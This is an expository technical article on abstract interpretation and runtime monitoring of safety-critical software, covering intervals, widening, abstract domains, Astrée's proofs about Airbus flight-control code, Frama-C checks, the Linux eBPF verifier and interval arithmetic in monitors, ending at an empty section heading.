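# Abstract interpretation for runtime monitoring of safety-critical software and neural networks

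## What over-approximation is and what a runtime monitor does

Abstract interpretation is a mathematical theory of how to compute, in finite time, a description that covers every behaviour a program can have. Tools that apply it analyse a program's text before it runs and can prove that certain errors, such as a division by zero or a write past the end of an array, will never occur. In runtime monitoring, a component called a monitor observes a system while it operates and raises an alarm when an observation breaks a rule. Engineers use both for safety-critical systems (those whose failure can kill people, such as flight controls, brakes and power plants). The two complement each other because a proof made before deployment shows which checks a monitor still has to make. Both were first used on ordinary programs, and researchers have since extended them to neural networks.

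Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed the theory in Grenoble in the 1970s. Cousot, in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, traces it to a summer school in 1973, where Radhia Cousot watched Edsger Dijkstra prove programs correct by inventing the intermediate facts that each proof needed. She wanted to calculate those facts instead. Almost no one read the first report, which was 126 pages in French. The Cousots then presented the method in English in 1976, with intervals of numbers as the main example. A year later, Cousot and Cousot (1977) published the general theory in *Abstract interpretation*, which most people now cite as the founding paper. Cousot and Halbwachs (1978), in *Automatic discovery of linear restraints among variables of a program*, extended the method from bounds on single variables to linear inequalities between several.

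### States, traces and properties

A program's state consists of its current position in the code and the value of every variable. A trace is the sequence of states in one execution. *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation* (Miné, 2017) uses the example of a small function that finds the remainder of A divided by B. The function sets R to A, then subtracts B from R while R is at least B. With A = 10 and B = 3, R takes the values 10, 7, 4 and 1, and the function returns 1. Other inputs give other traces, and there are infinitely many if integers can be any size.

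A property is a condition that a trace either satisfies or violates. Most of what follows concerns safety properties, which have the form "no bad state ever occurs". To prove one, an analyst looks for invariants, which are conditions that hold whenever any execution reaches a given point in the code. At the end of Miné's function, 0 ≤ R < B is an invariant.

Miné's function accepts B = 0, in which case the subtraction changes nothing and the loop runs forever. The invariant still holds, because no execution with B = 0 reaches the end of the function. Proving that no bad state occurs therefore does not prove that the program finishes, and a controller that hangs can be as dangerous as one that crashes.

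Testing checks only the traces that testers think to run. Static analysis examines the program text without executing it, and the kind relevant here aims to cover every trace.

### Why no tool can decide everything

No tool can accept any program and any property, always stop, and always answer correctly. Suppose a tool could decide whether any program ever divides by zero. Take any program P that contains no division and add a division by zero after its last line. The new program divides by zero exactly when P halts, so the tool would also decide whether P halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs do.

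A real controller has finite memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. But even ten 32-bit variables have 2³²⁰ (about 10⁹⁶) combinations of values, more than any computer could ever enumerate.

Every verification method therefore lacks something, and Miné, following a classification by the Cousots, sorts the methods by what they lack. Interactive theorem provers are not fully automatic, since a person has to guide the proof. Model checkers lack generality because they work on finite or otherwise tractable models, which somebody often has to extract from the program by hand. Abstract interpretation is automatic and covers all executions, but it is incomplete, meaning that the tool will sometimes fail to prove a property that is true.

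### Computing with sets of states

An over-approximation of the states a program can reach is a simpler set that contains all of them and possibly others. Abstract interpretation computes this set instead of the exact one. Let R be the states the program can reach, A the over-approximation and S the safe states. The analysis guarantees R ⊆ A, so if a check shows that A ⊆ S, then R ⊆ S and the program is safe. If part of A lies outside S, the check is inconclusive, because the program may never reach those unsafe states.

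An analysis is sound when it misses no possible behaviour, which here means that R ⊆ A always holds. A sound analysis can still be too imprecise to be useful, as when an analyser returns "any variable may have any value" for every program.

To compute with sets at all, an analyser needs a compact way of writing them down. An abstract domain is a family of simple descriptions that serves this purpose. The interval domain records a lower and an upper bound for each variable; with several variables the bounds together form a box. Two maps connect descriptions with the sets they stand for. The concretization map γ turns a description into the set of all values it covers:

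γ([a, b]) = { v : a ≤ v ≤ b }

The abstraction map α turns a set of values into its tightest description:

α(V) = [min V, max V], with a special description ⊥ for the empty set

So α turns the set {0, 3, 102} into [0, 102], and γ turns that interval back into 103 integers, 100 of which were not in the original set. Values get in on the round trip, and none get lost. The general condition behind this is the Galois connection. If ⊑ means "lies within" for descriptions, then for every set V and every description d,

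α(V) ⊑ d if and only if V ⊆ γ(d).

In words, d covers V exactly when the tightest description of V fits inside d. It follows that V ⊆ γ(α(V)) and that α(V) is the smallest sound description of V in the domain.

Some useful domains have no such smallest description. Miné gives the example of polygons enclosing a disc. One can always cut another corner off such a polygon, so none is the smallest. Soundness can still be defined, since its definition needs only γ, but the designer of the analysis has to choose an enclosing polygon and prove separately that the choice is sound.

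Each operation of the program also needs a counterpart that works on descriptions. An abstract operation g is a sound counterpart of the real operation f if

f(γ(d)) ⊆ γ(g(d)) for every description d,

and where a Galois connection exists the most precise sound counterpart is α ∘ f ∘ γ, that is, expand the description, apply the real operation, and describe the result. For intervals the common cases are easy:

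- addition: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- the test x < 100 on integers: [a, b] becomes [a, min(b, 99)], or ⊥ if nothing remains
- the join ⊔ of two paths through the code: [a, b] ⊔ [c, d] = [min(a, c), max(b, d)]

A chain of sound operations is also sound if the real operations are monotonic, meaning that a larger set of inputs never gives a smaller set of outputs. Operations on sets of program states meet this condition. This makes the method practical, because developers can prove a few dozen operations sound, one at a time, and the analysis of any program that uses them is then sound too. However, chaining operations can lose precision even when each one is as precise as possible. In an example of Miné's, a program doubles a value from {0, 1} and then keeps only results of at most 1, which leaves {0}. In intervals, doubling [0, 1] gives [0, 2], and the test cuts this to [0, 1]. Both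 steps are the best that intervals allow, but the result includes 1, which the program cannot produce.

### One loop by hand

Loops are where the method has to work for its living. Take this one, on integers:

```
x = 0
while x < 100:
    x = x + 3
```

The place that matters is the loop head, just before the test. An execution arrives there either from the first line, with x = 0, or from the end of the loop body, with a value 3 larger than one that passed the test. The set X of values that x can have at the loop head therefore satisfies

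X = {0} ∪ { v + 3 : v ∈ X, v < 100 }.

A solution of such an equation is a fixpoint, a set that one more round of the loop leaves unchanged. The smallest solution is exactly the set of values that occur: 0, 3, 6 and so on to 99, and then 102, which makes 35 values. The same equation in intervals uses the function

F([a, b]) = [0, 0] ⊔ ([a, min(b, 99)] + [3, 3]).

An analyser can start from ⊥ and apply F repeatedly. It gets [0, 0], then [0, 3], then [0, 6], and after 35 applications [0, 102], which F leaves unchanged. That many applications would be acceptable for this loop, but the analysis would be slow if the limit were a billion, and without any upper limit on x the intervals would grow for ever.

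A theorem of Tarski's gives a way to avoid this problem. Suppose F is monotonic on a complete lattice of descriptions, which is an ordered family where any collection of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Then every d with F(d) ⊑ d encloses the least fixpoint. The analyser may therefore guess any d, as long as it applies F once to confirm that F(d) ⊑ d.

Widening, written ∇, is a disciplined way of making the guess. Two conditions define it: d ⊔ e ⊑ d ∇ e, so that the result covers both arguments, and any sequence of repeated widenings must come to rest after finitely many steps. For intervals the usual choice keeps the bounds that held still and sends the others to infinity:

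[a, b] ∇ [c, d] = [a if a ≤ c, otherwise −∞; b if d ≤ b, otherwise +∞]

Cousot recalls that he and Radhia Cousot had first tried bisection and recurrence equations on loops, with moderate success. In the example, the first two descriptions are [0, 0] and [0, 3]. The lower bound is stable and the upper one has moved, so

[0, 0] ∇ [0, 3] = [0, +∞).

To check the guess, we compute F([0, +∞)). The test narrows [0, +∞) to [0, 99], adding 3 gives [3, 102], and joining the starting value gives [0, 102]. This lies within [0, +∞), so the guess is sound.

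It is also crude, and the check has just produced something better. Narrowing, written Δ, makes use of that. For e ⊑ d it must satisfy e ⊑ d Δ e ⊑ d, and repeated narrowing must also come to rest. On intervals it replaces infinite bounds and leaves finite ones alone:

[0, +∞) Δ [0, 102] = [0, 102]

Applying F again returns [0, 102] unchanged, so the analysis stops. The step down is safe because applying F to a description that encloses the least fixpoint gives another that encloses it, and narrowing picks a description between the two. The Cousots found that they could not simply run widening in reverse, because a downward jump can land below the least fixpoint, and the analyser would then report a false invariant.

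The loop ends when x is at least 100, so the interval at the exit is [0, 102] ∩ [100, +∞) = [100, 102]. The true value there is always 102.

The analysis has proved that x never exceeds 102 at the loop head or after the loop. It therefore fits in a signed byte, whose maximum is 127, and the program can later use it to index an array of 103 elements without going out of bounds. The exit values 100 and 101 are spurious, as are 68 of the 103 integers in the interval at the loop head.

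Whether the spurious values do any harm depends on how the program uses x next. Suppose the following line divides by x − 101. The real divisor is always 1, so the division is safe. But the analyser computes the interval [−1, 1] for the divisor, which contains zero, so it issues a static warning, meaning that it could not rule out an error. If the line divides by x − 102 instead, the real divisor is always 0 and the program crashes every time. The analyser computes the interval [−2, 0], which also contains zero, so it issues the same warning.

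Somebody has to tell the two cases apart, by reading the code or by running a more precise analysis. Adding a domain that tracks divisibility works here. It shows that x is always a multiple of 3, and since 102 is the only multiple of 3 in [100, 102], the combined analysis is exact. Another remedy is to work backwards from the supposed error. In Miné's example, a program takes x from [−10, 10] and divides by the absolute value of x only if x is not zero. An interval cannot leave out zero while keeping the values on both sides of it, so the forward analysis produces a static warning. The backward analysis starts at the division with a divisor of 0 and infers that x = 0. This contradicts the condition for reaching the division, so the tool can withdraw the warning without human help.

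### Choosing an abstract domain

Intervals treat each variable separately, but some proofs need the relation between two variables. In Miné's remainder function, for example, the loop subtracts B from R. Separate bounds or signs for R and B do not show that the result is non-negative, since the difference of two non-negative numbers can be negative. A domain of linear inequalities can record R ≥ B from the loop test, which implies that R ≥ 0 after the subtraction.

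Four domains are common in work on monitoring. Intervals bound each variable. Octagons add bounds on the sum and difference of any two variables. Polyhedra allow any set of linear inequalities. Zonotopes represent each variable as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns ε₁, …, εₘ, each between −1 and 1, and so relate variables through the unknowns they have in common.

A small program shows how the domains differ. It takes a real number x between 0 and 1 and sets y = 2x, so y − 2x is always 0. The table gives the tightest range for y − 2x that each domain allows, where n is the number of variables.

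| Domain | What it can express | Range for y − 2x | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | a ≤ x ≤ b | [−2, 2] | linear in n |
| Octagons | ±x ± y ≤ c | [−1, 1] | memory about n², time about n³ to tighten all constraints |
| Polyhedra | a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ c | 0 | exponential in the worst case |
| Zonotopes | xᵢ = cᵢ + gᵢ₁ε₁ + … + gᵢₘεₘ | 0 | n × m coefficients, and m grows during the analysis |

Octagons are more precise than intervals because they retain that y − x lies between 0 and 1, but they cannot express y = 2x. The zonotope sets x = 0.5 + 0.5ε and y = 1 + ε, so the unknown ε cancels in y − 2x.

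In this example, zonotopes seem to match the precision of polyhedra with less computation, but they can lose precision at branches. A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, so an if-test that cuts off one side usually leaves a shape that no zonotope matches, and the analysis has to enclose that shape in a larger zonotope. Zonotopes therefore suit long chains of linear arithmetic with few branches. None of the four domains can represent a hole or two separate regions, so using polyhedra would not have helped with the division by the absolute value of x.

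In most practical cases, the choice of domain depends on how much computation each one needs. Miné (2013), in *Static analysis by abstract interpretation*, gives the same linear complexity for intervals and exponential complexity for polyhedra, with an example that polyhedra prove safe and intervals do not. Venet, in *The Gauge Domain*, judged polyhedra impractical for programs of real size and thought even the polynomial-time alternatives too computationally demanding for large ones. Industrial practice is consistent with this view of polyhedra. Miné's 2012 lecture notes, *(Non-Relational) Numerical Abstract Domains*, list intervals and octagons among the domains of Astrée, an analyser for control software written in C, and explicitly exclude polyhedra. It is sensible to start with intervals and track relations between variables only where a static warning shows the need.

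### A monitor's verdict on one run

This analysis happens before the system runs and covers every execution, whereas monitoring covers only one. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) calls the complete, possibly infinite sequence of a system's states a run, and the finite part that has happened so far an execution. It defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. Online monitoring checks the system as it operates, while offline monitoring checks recorded traces.

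Let L(φ) be the set of traces that satisfy a property φ. A proof has to establish that every trace of the system is in L(φ), while a monitor only has to decide whether one trace w is. Deciding membership is far easier than deciding inclusion. For nondeterministic finite automata, a standard way of specifying sets of traces, membership takes very little memory to decide (the problem is NLOGSPACE-complete), while inclusion is PSPACE-complete and every known algorithm for it can take exponential time. A monitor also needs no model of the system, so it can observe a component whose source code is unavailable.

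The drawback is that a monitor deals with an unfinished trace, so Leucker and Schallhart argue for three verdicts. The verdict is "false" if no continuation of the trace can satisfy the property, "true" if every continuation will satisfy it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For the loop above and the property "x never exceeds 102", the verdict after 0, 3, 6 is inconclusive, since a later value might still be too large. If a memory fault turned x into 103, the verdict would be permanently false. If a system never stops, observation alone can never give the verdict "true" for a property of the form "this never happens". It can for some other properties, such as "nothing moves before initialisation", which becomes permanently true once initialisation has taken place without any earlier movement.

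A deployed monitor usually has to accept or reject, so designers treat "false" as an alarm and let the system continue otherwise. Acceptance then means that no violation has occurred so far. A monitor is sound for a property if its acceptance guarantees that property. A claim of soundness has to name the property, because "x has stayed below the limit until now" and "x will stay below the limit" are different guarantees. For a car approaching a wall, an alarm at the first violation of "the car never touches the wall" comes too late, so the designer has to monitor an earlier condition, such as the distance left for braking.

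In an article on steering safety-critical systems, Leucker gives two reasons to monitor a system that has already been verified: the compiler may contain bugs, and the environment may differ from the one assumed during verification. Leucker and Schallhart add that a proof often concerns a model of the system, and the implementation can differ from that model. They also recommend a second check on proved properties in safety-critical systems as a precaution. But monitoring without a proof gives no assurance before the system goes into service, uses time and memory on the machine it protects, and finds an error only when the error happens.

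The loop shows how the analysis and the monitor divide the work. Suppose that instead of the constant 3, the loop adds a whole number s that the program reads from a sensor in every round, and the sensor's data sheet specifies a value from 1 to 3. The interval analysis still gives [0, 102] at the loop head and [100, 102] at the exit. None of the exit values is spurious this time, since suitable readings can produce 100, 101 or 102. But the result now depends on the data sheet being correct, which no analysis of the program text can confirm. A monitor can check 1 ≤ s ≤ 3 with two comparisons each time the program reads the sensor. If the sensor returns 5 when x is 99, the monitor raises an alarm before the addition. Without the monitor, x would leave the loop at 104, outside the range that the analysis proved.

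## Proving software before use and checking the rest at runtime

A team that wants both a proof and runtime checks first writes down the property to prove and what it assumes about the environment. It then runs the analyser and reviews the warnings. Some point to real errors, which the team corrects. Others come from imprecision in the analysis, and a finer abstract domain may remove them. The rest depend on facts missing from the program text, such as the range of a sensor, and are the natural candidates for runtime checks. Airbus followed most of this procedure when it used Astrée on avionics software, and two of its engineers described the work in unusual detail.

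### The property and the assumptions

Astrée tries to prove that a C program has no runtime errors. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris count three kinds of error: violations of the C standard (such as an array index out of bounds), undefined operations (such as a floating-point division by zero) and breaches of the project's own rules (such as a 16-bit integer that overflows, even if the processor would wrap it around predictably). The tool can derive all these conditions from the source code, so nobody has to write a specification.

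The two engineers analysed a program that runs in an endless loop. On each pass, it reads its inputs, computes, writes its outputs and waits for the next clock tick. They had Astrée assume a minimum and a maximum for every input and at most 3,600,000 passes through the loop, which is ten hours of operation if a tick lasts 10 milliseconds. They also replaced the sine and cosine functions with stand-ins that can return any value from −1 to 1.

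Astrée does not check the facts users supply about the environment, but it does check their hints on how to analyse a piece of code more precisely. Souyris and Delmas explain in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that the proof stays sound as long as users supply only hints and true facts about the environment. Each of these facts is therefore something to monitor at runtime. The limit on running time, for example, needs a counter.

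### What Astrée proved about flight-control code

*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2007, first presented in 2003) describes how Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues built the tool. They began with a program that had run for ten years without a runtime error, so they could presume that every warning was false and use it to find weaknesses in the analyser. An earlier version of the analyser gave 1,200 false warnings on their main program. New domains and better-timed widening reduced these to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program.

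Applying octagons to all 10,000 global variables at once would have required far too much computation, so the developers applied them to 2,600 groups of about four variables each. They found that only 400 of the groups improved the result. Reusing the list of helpful groups in later runs cut memory use from 550 to 150 megabytes and running time from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes.

*The Astrée Static Analyzer*, from the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, where much of this work took place, reports the best-known result. In November 2003, Astrée proved without human help that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no runtime errors.

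| Source | Program | Lines of C | Static warnings | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchet and colleagues | largest of a family of control programs | 132,000 | 1,200, reduced to 11 or 3 | 1 h 40 min, later 40 min |
| ENS | A340 primary flight control | 132,000 | none left | 1 h 20 min |
| Delmas and Souyris | Airbus control program, aircraft not named | 200,000 after preprocessing | 467, then 327, 11 and 0 | about 6 h |

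The developers then extended Astrée to the A380's primary flight-control software, which had a million lines according to Cousot (2007). Airbus was using the tool on this software by the end of 2004, a few months before the aircraft's first flight.

These figures come from the tool's developers and their industrial partner, and they cover programs that suit the method. Another tool had generated most of the code from block diagrams, and it contained no recursion or dynamic memory allocation and very few uses of pointers. Ordinary C code would probably produce many more warnings. Souyris and Delmas also point out that a program without runtime errors is not necessarily safe. It can still compute the wrong rudder angle or compute the right one too late.

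### Sorting the static warnings

Astrée's first run on the 200,000-line program gave 467 static warnings. For each one, the engineers traced the data flow backwards, noting the computed interval of every variable, until they found where a range suddenly grew. One such place was a small piece of code named SYNC. Its input lay between about −5,000 and 6,700, but Astrée computed an output between −1,000,000 and about 1,400,000. When SYNC was applied again to that output, the computed interval grew to the whole range of single-precision numbers, so everything computed from it looked like a possible overflow.

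The engineers could not fix this themselves. They copied SYNC into a small test program and gave it to the Astrée team, who found that the analyser was widening too often and added an option to widen less often. With that option, 327 warnings remained.

Many of these warnings came from an interpolation function that divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries of a table. In the case the engineers examined, neighbouring entries always differ by more than 1, so the division is safe. But Astrée tracked the two indexes only as separate intervals, so it could not prove that they were neighbours. The engineers added directives that made it analyse the code separately for each value of the first index. After that, 11 warnings remained in the whole program.

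One of the 11 pointed to a real error. The program tested whether two hardware registers each held at least 25 and, if they did, divided by their sum. But the registers are volatile, so their contents can change at any moment, and the program read them again for the division. Both could have fallen to zero in between. A runtime check can fail in the same way unless the program reads the sensor once, stores the reading in an ordinary variable, and then checks and uses that copy.

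The team could not limit itself to the warnings that looked serious, because one warning can hide others. Suppose a program writes to entry i of a four-entry array, where i is between 0 and 10. Astrée issues a warning there and then assumes that i is at most 3, since the C standard does not define what happens otherwise. If the program later divides by a variable x that it has set to 1, Astrée gives no warning, even though a real write with i = 7 might overwrite x with zero.

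A runtime check can make the assumption i ≤ 3 true only if it prevents the write when i > 3. If the check only records the bad index and lets the program continue, Astrée's proofs about the later code don't apply to that execution.

### When to refine the analysis and when to add a check

Refining the analysis is worthwhile when the program itself guarantees the condition. Miné's *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors* gives the example of a rate limiter, a loop whose output Y follows an input X but changes by at most D per pass. X lies in [−128, 128] and D in [0, 16]. The limiter adds D to the old output only if the input is at least D higher, so Y can never exceed 128. Intervals cannot record this relation. After n passes they give the range [−128 − 16n, 128 + 16n], so the analysis eventually warns of an overflow that cannot happen. A runtime check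 on Y would run on every pass and never fail. A domain that relates the variables is better, particularly if the program contains hundreds of rate limiters.

The choice is less clear for a single false warning. Delmas and Souyris describe a second program, which converts messages between formats and looks up entries in a long table. The program adds an offset to a starting position. Interval analysis bounded the sum at 1,458, although no real execution goes beyond 1,118. To remove the warning, the engineers had to add directives and the Astrée team had to change how the tool combines intervals with octagons. One comparison before the lookup would have given the same protection, but it would have added a branch that no test on the real program could reach, and someone would have had to decide what the program should do in that branch.

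Blanchet and colleagues ruled out runtime checks for their programs because changing the certified compiler or the compiled code would have required an expensive recertification. A team that expects to need runtime checks should therefore include them in the design before certification starts.

Refining the analysis does not help when the missing fact lies outside the program. A 2012 post in *Public announcements* from Frama-C, a widely used platform for analysing C code, describes a program that divides one sensor value by another and stores the result in a 16-bit integer. The analyser warned of an overflow, but the developers replied that the sensors' specifications excluded it. The post argues that such a warning should be called a "verification point" rather than a "false alarm", because the code does not contain the information needed to dismiss it. In a few thousand lines of code, the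 analysis found a couple of real errors, many verification points and no false warnings. Most verification points call for a runtime check.

### One check on a sensor reading

Suppose a C program reads a table of 13 entries, numbered 0 to 12, at index (s − 20)/5, where s is an integer sensor value and the division drops the fraction. If s lies in [20, 80], the interval for the index is [0, 12] and every access is safe. If the only known constraint is that the sensor delivers a byte, s lies in [0, 255] and the index in [−4, 47]. The analyser then issues a static warning wherever the program uses the index.

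The programmer could check the index before every access, or check s once, just after reading it:

```
s = read_sensor();        /* any value from 0 to 255 */
if (s < 20 || s > 80)
    s = last_good;        /* last_good starts at 50 */
else
    last_good = s;
i = (s - 20) / 5;
v = table[i];
```

The team should now run the analyser again on the program with the check in it. The variable last_good starts at 50 and afterwards takes only values that passed the test, so it stays within [20, 80]. The same then holds for s on both branches, and the index lies in [0, 12]. The proof no longer needs any assumption about the sensor's range. (Whether an old reading is an acceptable substitute depends on the system and is a question for its designers.)

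This check rejects some harmless readings. A reading of 82, for example, gives 62/5, which C rounds down to 12, a valid index. Working backwards from 0 ≤ i ≤ 12 shows that every s from 16 to 84 gives a valid table index.

| Check | Readings accepted | Harmless readings rejected | How often it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ≤ s ≤ 80 | 61 | 8 | once per reading |
| 16 ≤ s ≤ 84 | 69 | none | once per reading |
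| 0 ≤ i ≤ 12 | 69 | none | at every access |

For memory safety alone, 16 ≤ s ≤ 84 is the best choice. But if the data sheet specifies values from 20 to 80, a reading of 82 suggests that the sensor is faulty, and other parts of the proof may rely on the narrower range. The first check is then the better choice, even though it rejects eight values that are safe for memory. None of the checks can detect a sensor that reports 40 when the true value is 70.

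### Generating the checks automatically

Writing many such checks by hand is slow, and a programmer may copy a condition wrongly. Frama-C can generate the checks automatically. Its value analysis, now called Eva, can write each condition it could not prove into the program as a formal annotation. Another component, E-ACSL, translates such annotations into C code that tests them during execution.

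The overhead of a runtime check depends on the condition it tests. A range check on an integer adds little, whereas checking that a pointer is valid requires the program to keep a record of its memory while it runs. A team should measure the overhead on the processor it will use and then repeat its execution-time analysis, because the added code invalidates any earlier bound.

### Assumptions taken from observed runs

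Sometimes no data sheet gives the range. *Observational Abstract Interpreters* (Mangal, 2020) proposes taking it from recorded executions. An observational abstract interpreter replaces some of its computed intervals with narrower ones that fit the observations, and inserts a runtime check for each replacement.

In Mangal's version for intervals, this happens when the program passes an argument to a function. Let v be the interval that the analysis has computed for the argument and o the tightest interval around the recorded values. The distance between v and o is either the difference between their lower bounds or the difference between their upper bounds, whichever is larger. If o lies within v and the distance reaches a fixed threshold, the analysis continues with o and records the hypothesis that the argument stays in o. The threshold prevents the analyser from adding checks that would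 hardly improve precision. Afterwards, the analyser adds a test for each hypothesis to the program, which aborts if a test fails.

Suppose the sensor readings in trial runs lay between 31 and 64. The computed interval is [0, 255], so the distance is 191, and the analyser adopts [31, 64] for any threshold up to that value. The index then lies in [2, 8], and every access to the table is safe, but a normal reading of 25 would abort the program. If a single glitch during the trials had produced a reading of 5, the hypothesis would have been [5, 64] and the index would have ranged from −3 to 8. The program would then run the added check without being proven safe. Mangal acknowledges that the hypotheses may be too weak for the proof, because they come from the observations and not from what the proof needs.

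The analysis is meant to cover everything the modified program can do except abort. Mangal believes this guarantee holds but does not prove it. A proof is difficult because the analysis step is not monotonic, meaning that learning more possible values can trigger a hypothesis and make the result smaller. The paper reports no experiments, and its language has little beyond integers, functions and conditionals. The approach is worth considering for suggesting ranges that an engineer then reviews. If the trial runs missed winter temperatures, the suggested range would exclude them, and only someone who knows the system is likely to notice.

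### The eBPF verifier

Linux uses abstract interpretation to decide whether to run small programs that users add to its kernel, the part of the operating system with full access to the machine. Users write these programs in extended Berkeley Packet Filter (eBPF), a language and runtime system. When a user loads a program, the eBPF verifier tries to prove that the program cannot touch forbidden memory, leak privileged data or crash. If the proof fails, the kernel refuses the program. The verifier has to decide without an expert sorting through warnings, and it has to be fast because someone is waiting for the program to load.

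One of the verifier's domains describes each bit of a number as 0, 1 or unknown, and the kernel calls such descriptions tristate numbers. The four-bit description 01?0 covers 4 and 6 but not 5, which any interval containing both would include. The kernel stores a description in two machine words and can add two of them in a few instructions. It used this arithmetic without a soundness proof until Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues (2021) proved, in *Sound, Precise, and Fast Abstract Interpretation with Tristate Numbers*, that addition and subtraction are sound and as precise as the domain allows. They could not prove the kernel's multiplication sound for numbers of every length, so they designed a new algorithm and proved it sound. The new algorithm was also about a third faster, and the Linux developers adopted it.

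The paper lists more than a dozen earlier reports of soundness bugs in the Linux verifier, and an attacker who gets a malicious program past it may be able to read and write any kernel memory. A proof from any analyser, including Astrée and Frama-C, is only as reliable as the analyser's own code, although the users of those two tools are not trying to get unsafe code past them.

The verifier also rejects some safe programs, and users often have to rewrite their code until it passes. An explicit check can help, but the programmer has to put it where the analyser can use it. In 2021, the tristate domain treated every bit of a division's result as unknown. In the sensor example, checking s before the division would therefore not have helped that domain, and the programmer would have had to check the index itself.

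### How the method goes wrong

Forgetting an assumption is the most dangerous mistake. For example, an engineer records the range of an input in a configuration file, and the analyser reports no warnings. Years later, somebody fits a different sensor, whose readings may fall outside that range, but nobody repeats the proof because the program hasn't changed. An operator can just as easily overlook the ten-hour limit on running time by leaving a system switched on overnight. Each assumption in the file needs either a monitor or a named person who confirms it again after every hardware change.

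Too many static warnings can also prevent a proof. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that, at a false-warning rate of 5 per cent, clearing the warnings by hand for a program of a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years. A team without that time will fix the obvious errors and stop, which improves the program but leaves it unproven. Turning every warning into a runtime check doesn't solve the problem. When compilers use static analysis to remove runtime tests, 5 to 15 per cent of the tests typically remain. That is acceptable for speed, but a program with 100,000 operations that might fail would still have 5,000 to 15,000 checks, each of which needs a sensible response.

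People sometimes count style checkers as static analysers (Kastner, 2010). Style checkers look for violations of coding rules and do not compute what the program can do, so getting few or no warnings from one is no evidence that the program is free of runtime errors.

Finally, a check is of little use if nobody has decided what should happen when it fails. Miné cites the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 as the event that made runtime errors notorious. The loss involved both a forgotten assumption and a bad response. The rocket's guidance software came from Ariane 4 and converted a horizontal velocity value to a 16-bit integer. The engineers had left that conversion unprotected because the value stayed small on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster and the value became too large for 16 bits. The processor detected the error, and the software shut the guidance unit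 down, as designed. That response made sense for a random hardware fault, since a backup unit was available. But the backup was running the same software and had already shut down for the same reason.

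## Monitoring with uncertain or missing measurements

The check on the table index compared an exact integer with fixed limits, but real measurements are rarely exact. A thermometer may be accurate only to within a degree, a network may drop messages, and the processor rounds the results of arithmetic. A monitor that ignores this uncertainty can accept a value that breaks the rule. To avoid this, a monitor can compute with abstract values, such as intervals, while the system runs. In static analysis, an interval covers the values a variable can take in all executions, whereas here it covers the values the true quantity may have in the current execution.

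### Interval arithmetic

Ramon Moore developed interval arithmetic in the 1960s to bound rounding errors in scientific computing. In *Dynamic interval analysis by abstract interpretation*, Cousot suggests that it may have been the first dynamic program analysis and proves it sound by abstract interpretation.

Computers store most real numbers as floating-point numbers (floats), which have a fixed number of binary digits. The decimal 0.1 has infinitely many binary digits, so a computer working in single precision stores roughly 0.1000000015 instead. Moore's method replaces each real number with two floats: the largest one that does not exceed it and the smallest one that is not below it. The program then computes with both ends, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. For subtraction, this gives

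[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d rounded down, b − c rounded up].

As for any abstract operation, soundness means that the result [l, h] contains every possible exact result f(x, y):

{ f(x, y) : x ∈ [a, b] and y ∈ [c, d] } ⊆ [l, h]

Processors normally round to the nearest float, which can break this condition. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100 must round the exact sum, 100.4, to either 100 or 101. If it rounds both ends of the interval to the nearest number, it gets [100, 100], which does not contain the exact sum. A monitor with a limit of 100 would then accept the result even though the true value is too large. Rounding outward gives [100, 101], which is sound. After 100 such additions, the exact value is 140. Rounding to the nearest number still gives 100, while rounding outward gives [100, 200], which is wide but correct.

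Constants need the same care. The float stored for 0.1 is not exactly 0.1, so an interval that uses it for both ends does not contain 0.1. When a test x < y succeeds, the upper bound of x can normally drop to the upper bound of y. But some processors compute incorrectly, so Cousot, following Monniaux's *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* (2008), suggests using the next larger float if the hardware might be at fault.

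### Tests with uncertain answers

Suppose a program tests x < 1 when x lies in [0.9, 1.1]. An ordinary float computation takes one branch, but because of rounding it may not be the branch an exact computation would take. A sound interval computation must follow both branches, with x in [0.9, 1] on one and in [1, 1.1] on the other. Both intervals contain 1 because these intervals always include their endpoints.

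Each uncertain test can double the number of paths, and Cousot (2021) warns in *Dynamic abstract interpretation* that this growth is exponential in the worst case. Twenty uncertain tests in a row could produce more than a million paths. A monitor can limit this growth by joining the two branches where they meet again, as a static analyser does, but it loses some precision.

When a test has no certain answer, most interval libraries either throw an exception or follow only one branch. An exception does no harm if the monitor catches it and treats the result as unknown. Following one branch is unsound because the exact computation might have taken the other. The monitor's developer therefore needs to know which of the two the library does.

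### Satisfied, violated or unknown

Interval arithmetic only computes bounds, so a monitor also needs a rule to check them against. For example, the rule might be that a temperature must not exceed 50 degrees, where the sensor's error is at most 1 degree.

| Reading | Possible true values | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | [47, 49] | satisfied |
| 49.5 | [48.5, 50.5] | unknown |
| 52 | [51, 53] | violated |

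The verdict is "satisfied" if the whole interval obeys the rule, "violated" if the whole interval breaks it, and "unknown" otherwise. In this example, every reading above 49 and up to 51 gives "unknown".

Unlike the "inconclusive" verdict on an unfinished trace, which waiting may settle, "unknown" means that the measurement is too coarse to decide whether the temperature exceeds 50 now. (Whether it will exceed 50 later is a separate question, which needs a model of how the system changes.)

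A monitor that can only accept or reject has to treat "unknown" as one of the two. If it rejects, it stays sound for the property "the true temperature is at most 50", but it raises an alarm for every reading above 49. If it accepts, it can miss a true temperature of almost 52. Rejecting is usually right for a safety limit, and a more accurate sensor is the best way to reduce the resulting false alarms.

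### Gaps in a stream of events

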